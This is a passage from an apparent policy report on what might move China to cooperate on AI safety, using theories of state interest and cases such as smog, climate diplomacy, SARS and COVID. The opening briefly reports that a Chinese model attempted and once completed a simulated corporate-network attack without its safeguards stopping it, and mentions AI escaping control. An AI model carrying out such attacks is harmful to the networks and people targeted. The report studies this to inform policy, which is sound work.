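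China's most direct reason to cooperate on safety itself is protection from accidents and attacks. Beijing can regulate Chinese laboratories but not American ones, whose systems could escape control or be obtained by criminals. Chinese companies' own models can also harm China. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone who downloaded them use the model against Chinese networks as easily as American ones.

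### Three theories of when states cooperate

Political scientists have tried to predict which of these interests will prevail. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simple method for environmental negotiations in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). They asked how badly a problem damages a country and how much the country would have to spend to reduce it, measured as a share of its economy. The second quantity is close to what this report calls the cost of compliance, which for AI also includes lost speed and freedom of action. Sorting both into high and low gives four predicted roles:

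| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander: little reason to demand strict rules, little reason to fear them | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| **High cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

China's role in AI cooperation depends on the subject. On capacity-building it is a pusher, since the rules it asks for would cost it little and would open markets. Limits on frontier development would cost it a lot, so on that subject it is an intermediate if its leaders believe China is highly vulnerable to AI risks, and a dragger if they don't. Since July 2026 they have asked for safeguards against loss of control while refusing to discuss the pace of development, which fits an intermediate better than a dragger. This classification is rough, because nobody has a measure of national vulnerability to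 AI comparable to measurements of acid rain.

How vulnerable a country's leaders believe it to be matters as much as how vulnerable it is. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002), a later restatement, accepts that vulnerability alone may not produce action, and that leaders respond to a scientifically informed perception of risk. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. The paper likewise expected China to favour cutting greenhouse gases if it came to see its low-lying coast as more vulnerable to rising seas. Such a change of view requires no change in the environment. By the same logic, an evaluation that revealed a dangerous ability in a Chinese AI model could change Beijing's position before any accident occurred.

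Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also expected an intermediate that signs an agreement to comply only partly. A dragger might sign to obtain resources from other countries or to influence the next round of negotiations, and then do little. A Chinese signature on an AI safety text would therefore be weak evidence that China's leaders are concerned about safety, unless keeping the promise required them to give something up.

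The theory has predicted countries' positions fairly well, but unevenly. It was largely correct about the ozone layer, but on acid rain it explained the pushers well and the other three groups badly. Ian Rowlands applied it to national climate policies and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews in five industrialised countries suggested that it misses two factors. Political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence on damage or cost, and Japan also wanted an active international role. Both factors seem important for China, where Xi has unusual personal authority and the country seeks international standing for its own sake.

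A larger problem with extending the theory from pollution to AI is that it leaves out relative gains, meaning how much a state gains or loses compared with its rival. A country that spends money on cleaner power stations rarely worries that its neighbour will overtake it militarily in the meantime, but Beijing and Washington both worry about this with AI.

Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector focus instead on bargaining power. In *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), they ask when a rising power will invest in an international regime, meaning the rules and institutions through which states manage a shared problem. They argue that a rising power invests more when it would do badly without the regime. When it has good alternatives, its behaviour depends on whether the other states need its support. If they don't, the rising power accepts the existing arrangements and leaves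 the others to maintain the regime. If they do, it threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions. Kastner and colleagues use these two conditions to explain changes in China's approach to North Korea's nuclear programme and to financial regulation.

While American companies had the frontier largely to themselves, China could let American and British institutes pay for research on testing dangerous models and read the results. That is harder to sustain now. A safety regime for frontier AI that excluded Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have a large gap, so China has become indispensable. The theory then predicts that China will bargain harder, with access to chips an obvious demand, unless its leaders also conclude that they would do badly without an agreement. How badly depends on the danger they have in mind. They can act alone against misuse of Chinese models, but they have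 no good alternative to cooperation if the danger is an American system that its makers cannot stop.

In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, Weiss and Wallace (2021) explain China's behaviour abroad by an issue's centrality, roughly how much it matters to the Party's survival, and its heterogeneity, or how divided domestic interests are over it. A government has little room to yield on an issue that is central to its rule. Divided interests give foreign partners potential allies in Beijing, but they also make a promise harder to carry out.

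AI matters to growth, censorship and military power, and the ministries that regulate it disagree with those that promote it. Some AI issues are more central to the Party's survival than others. Control over what chatbots say about the Party is central, and no ministry is likely to bargain over it. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon matters much less to the Party's survival, and even a regulator preoccupied with censorship has no reason to object to it. Weiss and Wallace also argue that Party rule fits badly with many principles of the liberal order but could coexist with an order based on state sovereignty. An AI agreement would fit such an order if each government tested its own companies' models, but not if an international body had power over them.

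The theories lead to different predictions about how China will act as AI becomes more important. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's account implies that growing danger should make China more cooperative, provided that its costs do not rise too. Kastner and colleagues' argument implies that China will become a more demanding partner as its capability grows. Weiss and Wallace's framework suggests that China will be less flexible if AI becomes more central to the Party's rule.

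### Did concern rise because Chinese models caught up?

Xiaomeng Lu has a more specific explanation than these theories for the change in Beijing's tone. Lu wrote in DigiChina's forum that decision-makers used to think regulating applications was enough, but grew more concerned as Chinese models neared the frontier. Lu also mentions that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a 2025 call for binding "red lines" on AI. China's leaders now have more reason to show such people that they share these concerns, particularly in countries where Chinese and American companies compete for customers.

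How close Chinese models are to the frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the American testing body, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

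In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model renewed the argument over how far China trails the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at about two weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. One of his reasons was that it had learned from the outputs of stronger models and so did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

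The government tests of hacking ability support Mowshowitz's view. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The best estimate for mid-2026 seems to be a gap of four to eight months, with near parity in some kinds of coding and a wide gap in cyberattacks.

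The gap has probably narrowed, but the timing does not match China's statements very well. China's ambassador called for a "stop button" in 2023, when American laboratories dominated the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, yet China's action plan that July contained less about human control than its 2023 statements. If closeness to the frontier were the main cause, China's language on human control should have become stronger that year.

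Lu's argument is stronger if what matters is the absolute capability of Chinese models. A model six months behind the frontier in 2026 is far more capable than any model of 2023, so the danger to China from its own systems can grow while their gap with the frontier stays the same. This can happen quickly. In the hacking tests, the most cyber-capable open model in June 2026, another Chinese system called GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps on the simulated network, and Kimi K3 passed that a month later.

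China's future choices could help show whether its leaders have really changed their view or are being opportunistic. Leaders who mostly want standing would favour safety work that foreign customers can see, such as published evaluations. Leaders who fear the models would also restrict dangerous releases, even at a commercial cost. Media reports in July suggested that Beijing might limit foreign access to some Chinese open models, which looks like such a restriction. But Rebecca Arcesati cautioned in DigiChina's forum that the motive could equally be to stop valuable know-how from leaking abroad. By Lu's own assessment, China currently places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

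### A worked example

An invented example can show how these interests combine. Suppose that China and the United States consider a mutual safeguard: each government would make its companies pass the same tests before releasing a frontier model. China accepts if

(p₀ − p₁)·D + S > C + q·R

where

- p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a disaster, as China's leaders perceive them, without and with the safeguard;
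- D is the damage that a disaster would do to China;
- S is the gain in standing from taking part;
- C is the cost of compliance;
- q is the chance that the United States cheats;
- R is China's relative loss if it does.

The left side contains the benefits and the right side the drawbacks, all in the same arbitrary units. These values are made up for illustration: p₀ = 2%, p₁ = 1%, D = 1000, S = 2, C = 8, q = 50% and R = 20.

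| Case | Benefits | Costs | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 + 2 = 12 | 8 + 10 = 18 | Refuses |
| An incident raises p₀ to 5% and p₁ to 2% | 30 + 2 = 32 | 8 + 10 = 18 | Accepts |
| Better information cuts q to 10% | 10 + 2 = 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 | Accepts |

China refuses at first even though it believes the safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster. It could change its mind if a frightening incident made the safeguard seem more valuable. It could also change its mind without anyone becoming more afraid, if it gained a better way of checking what American companies are doing.

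Greater fear alone would not make China accept the safeguard. If the incident raised the perceived chances to 5% without the safeguard and 4% with it, the safeguard would still remove only one percentage point of risk, the benefits would stay at 12 and China would still refuse. With the other numbers unchanged, China would accept only if it believed that the safeguard removed more than 1.6 points, if q fell below 20%, or if the value of standing, S, rose from 2 to more than 8. The large increase needed in S suggests that prestige is more likely to bring China to a summit than to make it accept a burdensome rule.

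The formula makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it assumes that the safeguard protects China equally well whether or not the United States cheats. If the protection instead disappears when the United States cheats, the expected reduction in risk has to be multiplied by 1 − q. After the incident, the benefits are then 15 + 2 = 17 and the costs are 18, so China no longer accepts. With better information, the benefits are 9 + 2 = 11 and the costs are 10, so it still accepts. On these numbers, verification both reduces the expected loss from cheating and makes the protection more reliable.

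The formula has other omissions that are harder to fix with arithmetic. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe, and officials who disagree about it by a factor of ten will reach opposite conclusions from the same formula. The terms also affect one another. An incident caused by an American company might both raise the perceived danger and convince Beijing that American companies cannot be trusted to keep their promises. Suspicion that safety rules are meant to contain China would raise both C and R. The formula also leaves out that China might be tempted to cheat, and that the United States makes a similar calculation, with its own doubts about China.

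The formula also treats China as a single decision-maker. In practice, one ministry may bear most of the burden while another gets the credit, and a leader can override both. In the acid rain negotiations, for example, Britain's environment department was willing to sign an agreement on sulphur emissions, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta record in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*.

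Finally, a country that would gain from an agreement may still refuse the first offer. In the original version of the incident case, China's net benefit is 14. If Chinese negotiators thought Washington needed the safeguard even more, they could hold out for looser export controls and accept only once they believed Washington would concede nothing more.

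## Did harm at home change China's position on climate change?

Climate change is the best-known case in which China went from resisting an international agreement to helping make one. Many observers attribute the change to the smog that covered Chinese cities in 2013. If they are right, an AI accident inside China might similarly change its diplomacy.

Smog and climate change are separate problems, but both come largely from burning coal, so a government can reduce both by burning less of it. In 2013 the Chinese public was angry about smog, and a warmer climate was a separate and more distant worry. The case therefore tests the slightly different claim that a country will accept a global commitment when fixing a local harm already achieves much of what the commitment requires.

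### From Copenhagen to the 2035 target

China long treated environmental limits as a threat to its growth. According to *Clear waters and green mountains*, a study of Xi's climate policy by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a Chinese delegate to the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm reportedly said that countries must not "give up eating for fear of choking". The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries. China defended that division for years by citing "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that rich countries caused most of the warming and should act first.

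At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, China refused a mandatory target for cutting its emissions, the South China Morning Post later reported. China's only official side event was a scholarly presentation on each country's past emissions. Its argument was that, judged by those emissions, China still had room to emit while the United States and the EU were already in carbon "bankruptcy", according to Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015). The summit failed to produce a binding deal, and China took much of the blame.

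In January 2013, severe smog settled over Beijing. That year, China's levels of PM2.5, particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs, reached as high as 40 times World Health Organization limits, according to the Shanghai news site Shine. Tourist visits to Beijing fell by almost 15 percent in the first half of the year. Of the 74 cities that set up the first PM2.5 monitoring networks in 2013, 71 failed the national standard, and their average reading was 2.1 times the limit, according to the *Special Policy Study on Performance Evaluation on the Action Plan* (2020) by CCICED, a council that advises the Chinese government.

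Air pollution was already harming people in China before 2013. *Perceptions of Health Co-Benefits in Relation to Greenhouse Gas Emission Reductions*, a survey of residents in three Chinese cities, cites an estimate that it caused about 1.2 million premature deaths in the country in 2010. Part of the change in 2013 was that the pollution became more visible, because people could see the smog and cities had begun to publish what was in it.

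The government responded within eight months. The State Council's *Air Pollution Prevention and Control Action Plan* (2013), issued on 10 September, said that pollution "harms people's health and affects social harmony and stability". It required PM2.5 cuts of 25 percent around Beijing, 20 percent in the Yangtze delta and 15 percent in the Pearl River delta by 2017. China rarely issues such a plan outside its five-year planning cycle, and the Wilson Center, an American research institute, attributed the timing to the January smog. The New York Times' *China's Plan to Curb Air Pollution Sets Limits on Coal Use* (2013) called the plan the most concrete response yet to growing public criticism.

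Coal was the hardest part to settle. The central government and the provinces had argued over it for months, according to Dialogue Earth's *Scepticism over China's air pollution plans*. Later in September, the environment ministry released a plan for Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Shandong to cut their combined coal use by 83 million tonnes by the end of 2017, as Wu (2013) reported in *Pollution control plan to slash PM2.5*.

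China's diplomacy changed more slowly. In November 2014, Xi and President Obama jointly announced their countries' climate goals, and the announcement helped prepare the Paris Agreement of December 2015. At Paris, China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak by 2030. It also promised to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its energy supply to 20 percent and to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 60 to 65 percent from 2005 levels.

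These promises left China a lot of room to increase its emissions. An intensity target lets emissions rise if the economy grows fast enough. If China's economy in 2030 were four times its 2005 size, for example, China could meet the target while emitting 40 to 60 percent more than in 2005. China also set a latest date for its emissions to peak, but no limit on how high the peak could be.

In 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would reach net zero emissions by 2060. CSIS's *Assessing China's New Climate Commitments* compares that pledge with his next one, in September 2025. He said then that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035 and raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30 percent, according to *President Xi announces China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contributions* (2025) from the state broadcaster CGTN. Carbon Brief's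 *Q&A* (2025) describes this as China's first absolute target for reducing emissions. The target was also modest, as China could meet it with emissions 28 percent above their 2010 level, excluding land use and forestry, according to Climate Action Tracker's independent assessment, *2035 NDC*.

### How cleaner air cut carbon

Burning coal releases sulphur, soot and carbon dioxide together, so a city that replaces a coal boiler with a gas one gets cleaner air and also emits less carbon dioxide. Economists call the cut in carbon dioxide a co-benefit, because the city would have wanted the new boiler for the cleaner air alone.

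Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Co-benefits of CO2 emission reduction from China's clean air actions between 2013-2020*. They modelled how much more fuel China would have burned without five types of clean-air measure: closing outdated industrial capacity, upgrading industrial boilers, moving households off coal, closing or upgrading small polluting factories, and scrapping old vehicles. Under these measures, more than 29 million households gave up coal heating and about 660,000 small factories closed or upgraded.

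Together, the five measures avoided 2.66 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2013 and 2020. Filters and scrubbers, which use energy to clean exhaust gases, added 0.23 billion tonnes. The net reduction of 2.43 billion tonnes equalled 3.1 percent of China's emissions over the period. Without it, China's emissions would have grown more than twice as much since 2013.

The pattern across provinces supports the link. Provinces with stricter pollution policies generally had larger falls in both PM2.5 and carbon dioxide. Hebei, Shandong and three other provinces made the biggest carbon savings, equal to 5.9 to 13.2 percent of their own 2020 emissions. Tibet and Hainan, which have China's cleanest air, made the smallest. However, the estimates rely on unpublished government data about how fully officials carried out each measure. China also had economic reasons to close outdated steel and cement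 plants, so it might have closed some of them even without the smog.

These measures cost an average of about $96 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, compared with $11 to $12 for renewable energy, so a government interested only in the climate would have chosen something else. Shi and colleagues argue that the health gains could make up for the cost, which is also why the measures made political sense.

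Public anger also made it risky for China's leaders to delay. According to the Lowy Institute, 76 percent of Chinese respondents to a 2015 Pew Research Center survey called air pollution a big problem, and only corruption ranked higher among their concerns. Early that year *Under the Dome*, a documentary about the smog, drew more than 100 million views within 24 hours. The environment minister praised it, but within a week the propaganda authorities ordered all websites to delete it. An insider interviewed for the study said the authorities objected less to the film's message than to a public outcry outside their control. The leaders therefore had reason to clean the air both because pollution was damaging people's health and because people might organise around the issue.

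On the day the Paris talks opened, the air quality index in parts of northern China reached 500, compared with less than 100 in an average American city, according to a Lowy Institute review of Chinese media coverage. Beijing issued its first pollution "red alert" and closed schools during the talks, the Los Angeles Times' *China, U.S. relationship key in climate agreement* (2015) reported.

### What else could explain the shift

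China had begun to act on climate change before the January smog. In The Diplomat's *China and the Long Game on Climate*, Marina Kaneti of the National University of Singapore traces China's climate policy to the Kyoto years. The State Council set up a climate coordination group in 1998, and the government discussed a national climate programme in 2007 and created a climate department in 2008. China had also been trying to reduce its energy and carbon intensity since the mid-2000s. At the Durban talks in 2011, more than a year before the smog, it first signalled that it was willing to reach a legally binding agreement in 2015.

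The 2013 air plan built on many earlier measures, including binding pollution targets, according to *Major Developments in China's Air Pollution Policies* (2014), a review by the Japanese institute IGES. The smog seems to have sped up an existing policy, and China's position at Durban is hard to explain by the smog because Durban came first.

American diplomacy is another possible explanation. Lina Li, a carbon-market specialist at the consultancy adelphi, wrote in 2016 that climate had become one of the few subjects on which Washington and Beijing could work together, and that China valued its relationship with the United States more than almost any other. But this explanation partly depends on the smog, which had already made the kind of deal the Americans offered attractive to China. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, told the Los Angeles Times that his side had noticed China's environmental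 problems in 2013 and "tried to tap into that".

China also had a growing commercial interest in a low-carbon world. By 2017 it was investing over $100 billion a year in renewable energy at home, more than twice as much as the United States, and five of the six largest solar manufacturers were Chinese. Smog policy had little to do with this. Shi and colleagues left renewables out of their calculation because they did not consider the growth in renewable energy a result of the clean-air campaign. They estimated that if coal and other thermal plants had supplied the extra renewable electricity instead, emissions between 2013 and 2020 would have been 3.78 billion tonnes higher, which is over one and a half times the net saving from the clean-air measures.

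After Copenhagen, China also did not want others to call it a "blocker", as Lina Li put it, and Xi wanted to present the country as a responsible great power. Reputation can explain why China wanted to be on the winning side in Paris, but not why its leaders would accept limits on coal. China could have sought a better image through climate aid to poorer countries, which it also offered.

Most accounts from the time combine these causes and treat pollution as a major one. Dimitri de Boer, an environmental specialist quoted in *China's efforts on climate deal partly down to its pollution* (Watt, 2015), said environmental issues had become more important "to the Chinese public and therefore to the Chinese government". Li Jing, in the South China Morning Post, credited economic restructuring along with public pressure over pollution. The restructuring matters because limiting coal slows growth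 less in a country moving from heavy industry towards services. In October 2014, a month before the joint announcement with Obama, Wang Tao of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that Beijing had become comfortable with slower growth and saw a "synergy" between fighting smog and cutting carbon.

Lina Li made the strongest claim, calling the overlap between pollution control and climate action the fundamental cause of China's shift. She may be right about the Paris Agreement, but she does not compare the years before and after the smog, and she acknowledges that provincial governments still cared most about growth.

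In 2013 Li Shuo, a Beijing environmentalist then at Greenpeace, suggested to Chinese policymakers that they take the lead on climate change. Officials "rejected the idea immediately", he told Coco Liu of the South China Morning Post in *The real reason for China's U-turn on climate change*. They feared that developed countries would take advantage of such a move and force China to cut its emissions.

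This is one campaigner's memory from about four years later, and he did not name the officials. But it fits the order of events. In the year when smog was worst and the State Council was ordering coal cuts, officials still saw an international commitment as a trap, so harm at home had changed domestic policy but not yet diplomacy. By January 2017, Xi was urging the United States to stay in the Paris Agreement, and China's climate envoy Xie Zhenhua said the country was "capable of taking a leadership role". By then, the coal cuts were under way, so promising them abroad required little extra action. The United States had also made its own promises alongside China's, which made a one-sided bargain less likely.

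The 2020 pledge is harder to attribute to smog. By then the average PM2.5 level in the 74 cities had fallen from 72 to 34 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly the national limit. If dirty air had mainly driven China's diplomacy, the country should have made its most ambitious promise when the air was worst. American pressure cannot explain the pledge either, because President Trump had rejected the Paris Agreement. China's clean-energy industry and its interest in international standing explain the pledge better. The target was also 40 years away, so it required very little of the current leadership.

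### How far the shift went

China now builds more clean energy than any other country and still adds a great deal of coal power. It installed a record 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, more than half of the world's additions, according to The Straits Times' *China coal plant building surges despite record renewable energy additions*. That year, developers also proposed or revived a record 161 gigawatts of coal projects. Another 30 gigawatts of coal power began operating in the first half of 2026, up 43 percent on a year earlier, while only 2.7 gigawatts retired. Those figures come from *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026), by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Helsinki think tank.

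Building a new coal plant does not always increase coal use, because many plants run below capacity. China's emissions fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and coal use fell by three percent, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026). CREA, which made the estimate, attributed the drop largely to disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, a disruption that also sped up the switch to electric transport. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) found that emissions had fallen by one percent in the previous quarter, even though coal use rose.

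Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in The Wire China in March 2026 that China was on course to fall well short of the 18 percent cut in carbon intensity required by its plan for 2021 to 2025. Beijing declined to set an annual target in either 2024 or 2025. Several high-level groups that once coordinated climate policy had not met for years, and central environmental inspectors had turned from carbon back to conventional pollution. Thomas blamed weak demand, falling property prices and strained local finances, which made limits on output politically difficult.

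Thomas thinks Beijing has reordered its priorities but not abandoned climate action. Clean-energy sectors supplied more than a third of China's economic growth in 2025, by Carbon Brief's analysis, so supporting them also stimulates the economy. China's clean-technology exports passed $220 billion that year, according to Mother Jones' *John Kerry* (2026). Chinese diplomats increasingly defend those sales. At the COP30 summit in Brazil in November 2025, they pressed for language against "unilateral measures" such as carbon border taxes and tariffs on electric vehicles. China also declined to invest in Brazil's rainforest fund, as The Japan Times' *Why China isn't filling climate leadership void after U.S. retreat* (2025) reported.

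When Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement again, China did not take its place. Li Shuo, in *Will China Assume Greater Climate Leadership in Light of U.S. Retreat?*, predicted that Beijing would "talk less, do more" in 2026. He cited China's economic anxiety, its belief that the countries responsible for past emissions should lead, and its doubts that Western governments would keep their promises. The last reason resembles what officials told him in 2013. China was now much richer and had the world's largest clean-energy industry, but it still worried that other countries would abandon their share of the burden.

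China sent mixed signals about climate leadership in 2026. In March, its new five-year plan promised for the first time to "lead" global climate governance. In November, China ruled out hosting the 2028 climate summit, for reasons that remain unclear, according to the National Herald's *China rules out hosting COP33 climate summit in 2028*. A database of Chinese-led climate projects lists 88 founded since 1991, most of them after 2008. Sun Yixian, who helped compile it, said in *Dr Sun Yixian on his new database tracking Chinese climate 'leadership'* (Patel, 2026) that the projects' most common activity was sharing information and the least common was providing money.

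The COP31 summit in Turkey, the closest thing to a repeat of Copenhagen, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. This time the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a final text that did not mention fossil fuels, while a bloc of developing countries that includes China was prepared to go on, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 ends without a deal*. The agreement China was willing to accept would have required little of its coal industry. The day after the summit ended, the state-run newspaper's editorial *With its own climate governance arrears unpaid* (2026) rejected calls for China to lead and defended its effort to put trade barriers on the agenda.

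### What kind of cause domestic harm was

Like smog, power shortages have affected Chinese people directly. In 2021 and 2022, they stopped production at some factories, and one city imposed rolling blackouts. The government signalled that it wanted more coal plants, and applications and permits surged. The Independent's *Why China is building so many coal plants* traces the 78 gigawatts of coal power that opened in 2025 to those permits. The smog and the blackouts were both visible harms that threatened the government's standing, and it responded quickly to each, burning less coal after the smog and approving more coal plants after the blackouts.

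Whether China's response to smog also helped the climate depended on the remedy. In 2013, the quickest ways to clean the air included closing old boilers and factories, which also cut carbon emissions. After 2017, with the worst of them gone, clean-air policy relied more on filters and scrubbers, and the carbon savings grew more slowly. At COP31, environment minister Huang Runqiu reported that China had fitted 1.17 billion kilowatts of coal power with "ultra-low-emission" equipment, according to Global Times' *China's clean energy products win global praise for driving green transition*. Such equipment removes soot and sulphur but not carbon dioxide, so a power station fitted with it can go on burning coal for decades without producing the kind of smog that angered people in 2013.

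Domestic harm explains the speed of the 2013 air plan well, and it probably made the climate promises of 2014 and 2015 easier to make because China was already reducing its coal use. Given what it had said at Durban, China might have signed at Paris without the smog, but it would have had less to offer. The harm did not create China's interest in a climate agreement or remove its suspicion that rich countries would exploit one. It also has not sustained the commitments that go beyond what clean air requires. China had promised to reduce coal consumption gradually between 2026 and 2030, but CREA's *China Climate Transition Outlook 2025* (2025) notes that this promise is missing from China's 2035 pledge.

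## What changed China's position on epidemics, ozone, mercury, weapons and cyber theft?

In the climate case, public anger about smog, American diplomacy and commercial interest all pushed China in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Other global problems make these influences easier to compare. Epidemics have killed people in China and frightened many more. Ozone loss, nuclear testing and the theft of American trade secrets did little damage that the Chinese public noticed, yet China made international commitments on all three.

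### HIV/AIDS and SARS

Doctors found China's first known HIV case in 1985, in an American tourist, and for years many Chinese people thought AIDS came from a Western way of life. The government did not build a comprehensive national response until the late 1990s. By then infections were rising, and the UN's AIDS programme warned that 10 million people in China could have HIV by 2010. In 2001 China signed a UN declaration of commitment on the disease. It eventually took part in 267 international projects, and the Global Fund, an international financing body, approved $1.81 billion for its work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

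The HIV epidemic gave China a reason to act, and foreign money reduced the cost. Accepting help also brought little blame, because the disease was usually said to have come from abroad. Officials in Henan province were much less open about villagers who had caught HIV in the 1990s by selling their blood plasma, because local health authorities had run some of the collection stations.

China could not blame SARS, a severe respiratory disease, on a foreign source. The disease first appeared in the southern province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002, according to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010). The provincial government told Beijing about it on 8 February 2003. Six days later, the health ministry assured the World Health Organization (WHO) that the disease was under control. On 21 February an infected traveller from Guangdong arrived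 at a Hong Kong hotel, from which the virus spread around the world. China still insisted on 17 March that the outbreak was "well under control", and a WHO team could not investigate in Guangdong until 3 April.

On 8 April Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told *Time* magazine that Beijing was underreporting its cases. The leadership declared a national "war" on the virus on 17 April. Three days later it dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the ministry announced nine times as many confirmed cases as it had the day before.

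Chinese officials had several reasons to keep quiet about SARS. International rules at the time did not require China to report a new disease, and "atypical pneumonia", as doctors then called it, was not on the domestic list of diseases that local authorities had to report. News had to pass from hospitals through several levels of government, and each official who passed it on risked their career. The national legislature was also about to hold its annual meeting, during a change of leadership.

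The Chinese government kept a deadly disease inside the country secret for almost five months. It changed this policy when secrecy had failed. By then, patients had appeared in other countries, a whistleblower's account had reached the foreign press, and the WHO had, without China's consent, warned against travel to Guangdong. The harm was also greatest by then, so the dates alone don't show whether harm or exposure changed the policy. But the jump in the official count suggests that exposure mattered a great deal, since the ministry cannot have discovered most of those patients overnight.

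China opened up substantially after SARS. The Asian Development Bank estimated that the outbreak cost China $6.1 billion, or 0.5 percent of its GDP. Government spending on public health nearly doubled between 2002 and 2006. In 2004 China introduced an online system that let hospitals report 37 diseases to the national authorities without waiting for local officials. It joined the WHO's tobacco treaty, although it is the world's largest producer and consumer of tobacco. In 2006 it successfully nominated Margaret Chan to lead the WHO. She was the first candidate China had put forward to head a UN agency. When swine flu appeared abroad in 2009, the cabinet met to plan a response before China had any cases.

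Chan and colleagues conclude that SARS was only partly a turning point for China. China became more open and more active, but its approach remained "state-centric". It preferred to work with governments and UN agencies, and tolerated other groups only where they did not weaken its control. The evidence includes informal conversations with three senior health officials, who had an interest in saying that China had learned from SARS. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2010, before another dangerous virus spread from China.

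### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origins

China reported COVID-19 faster than it had reported SARS. It informed the WHO in early January 2020, within days of the central government learning of the outbreak in Wuhan, and released the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January. But the online reporting system that China had built to give early warning failed to do so. Once again the public heard first from doctors, including Li Wenliang, who posted warnings on social media and later died of the disease.

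From January 2020 to December 2022, China's government tried to eliminate COVID-19 at home through lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, and continued even after the WHO warned that the policy was unsustainable. It abandoned the policy abruptly as protests spread in Chinese cities. Foreign advice seems to have had less influence than during the SARS epidemic in 2003.

China has become less open about the origins of the virus. In March 2026 the WHO said that China, despite repeated requests, had still not provided crucial details about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and about work and biosafety at the city's laboratories, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026). The WHO's expert group considers several explanations credible and says nobody can be certain without more information.

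The United States has also withheld information. The Trump administration officially holds that the virus leaked from a Wuhan laboratory, as the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) states. But NDTV's *World Health Body Urges US To Share Covid Origins Intel* reported that the United States left the WHO in January 2026 without sharing the intelligence it says it has. Refusing to share data is therefore weak evidence about where the virus came from. A government may refuse because it knows something damaging, fears what an investigation might find, or expects its accusers to misuse whatever it provides.

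Chatham House, a British think tank, studied which crises lead to international cooperation and counts COVID-19 as a failure. It concluded that a crisis is least likely to produce new rules when its origins are contested, when people distrust the experts for political reasons, and when governments can blame a specific actor. The 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, hurt all the major economies at once, and institutions to coordinate a response already existed.

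But blame does not always prevent cooperation. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed to binding nuclear safety conventions, even though everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. Chatham House credits this partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments a place to negotiate. Another likely reason is that radiation detectors in Sweden had already revealed the accident, so the Soviet government had less to conceal.

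Relations with Washington had also worsened since SARS. After 2003, American specialists helped train the staff of China's new disease-control centres. By 2020 the two governments were in a trade war, and each used the pandemic to argue that the other's system had failed. Rivalry may explain some of the secrecy that seems to come from fear of blame, but the two causes are hard to separate because a rival has more reason to assign blame and keep repeating it.

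### Why officials conceal harm

A simple calculation shows why a serious harm can lead to less openness. Suppose that an official who reports an outbreak promptly will suffer blame B. An official who hides it suffers nothing if the secret holds. If someone exposes it, which happens with probability p, the official suffers B plus a further penalty F for the concealment. Hiding the outbreak then looks better when

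p·(B + F) < B, or equivalently p < B / (B + F).

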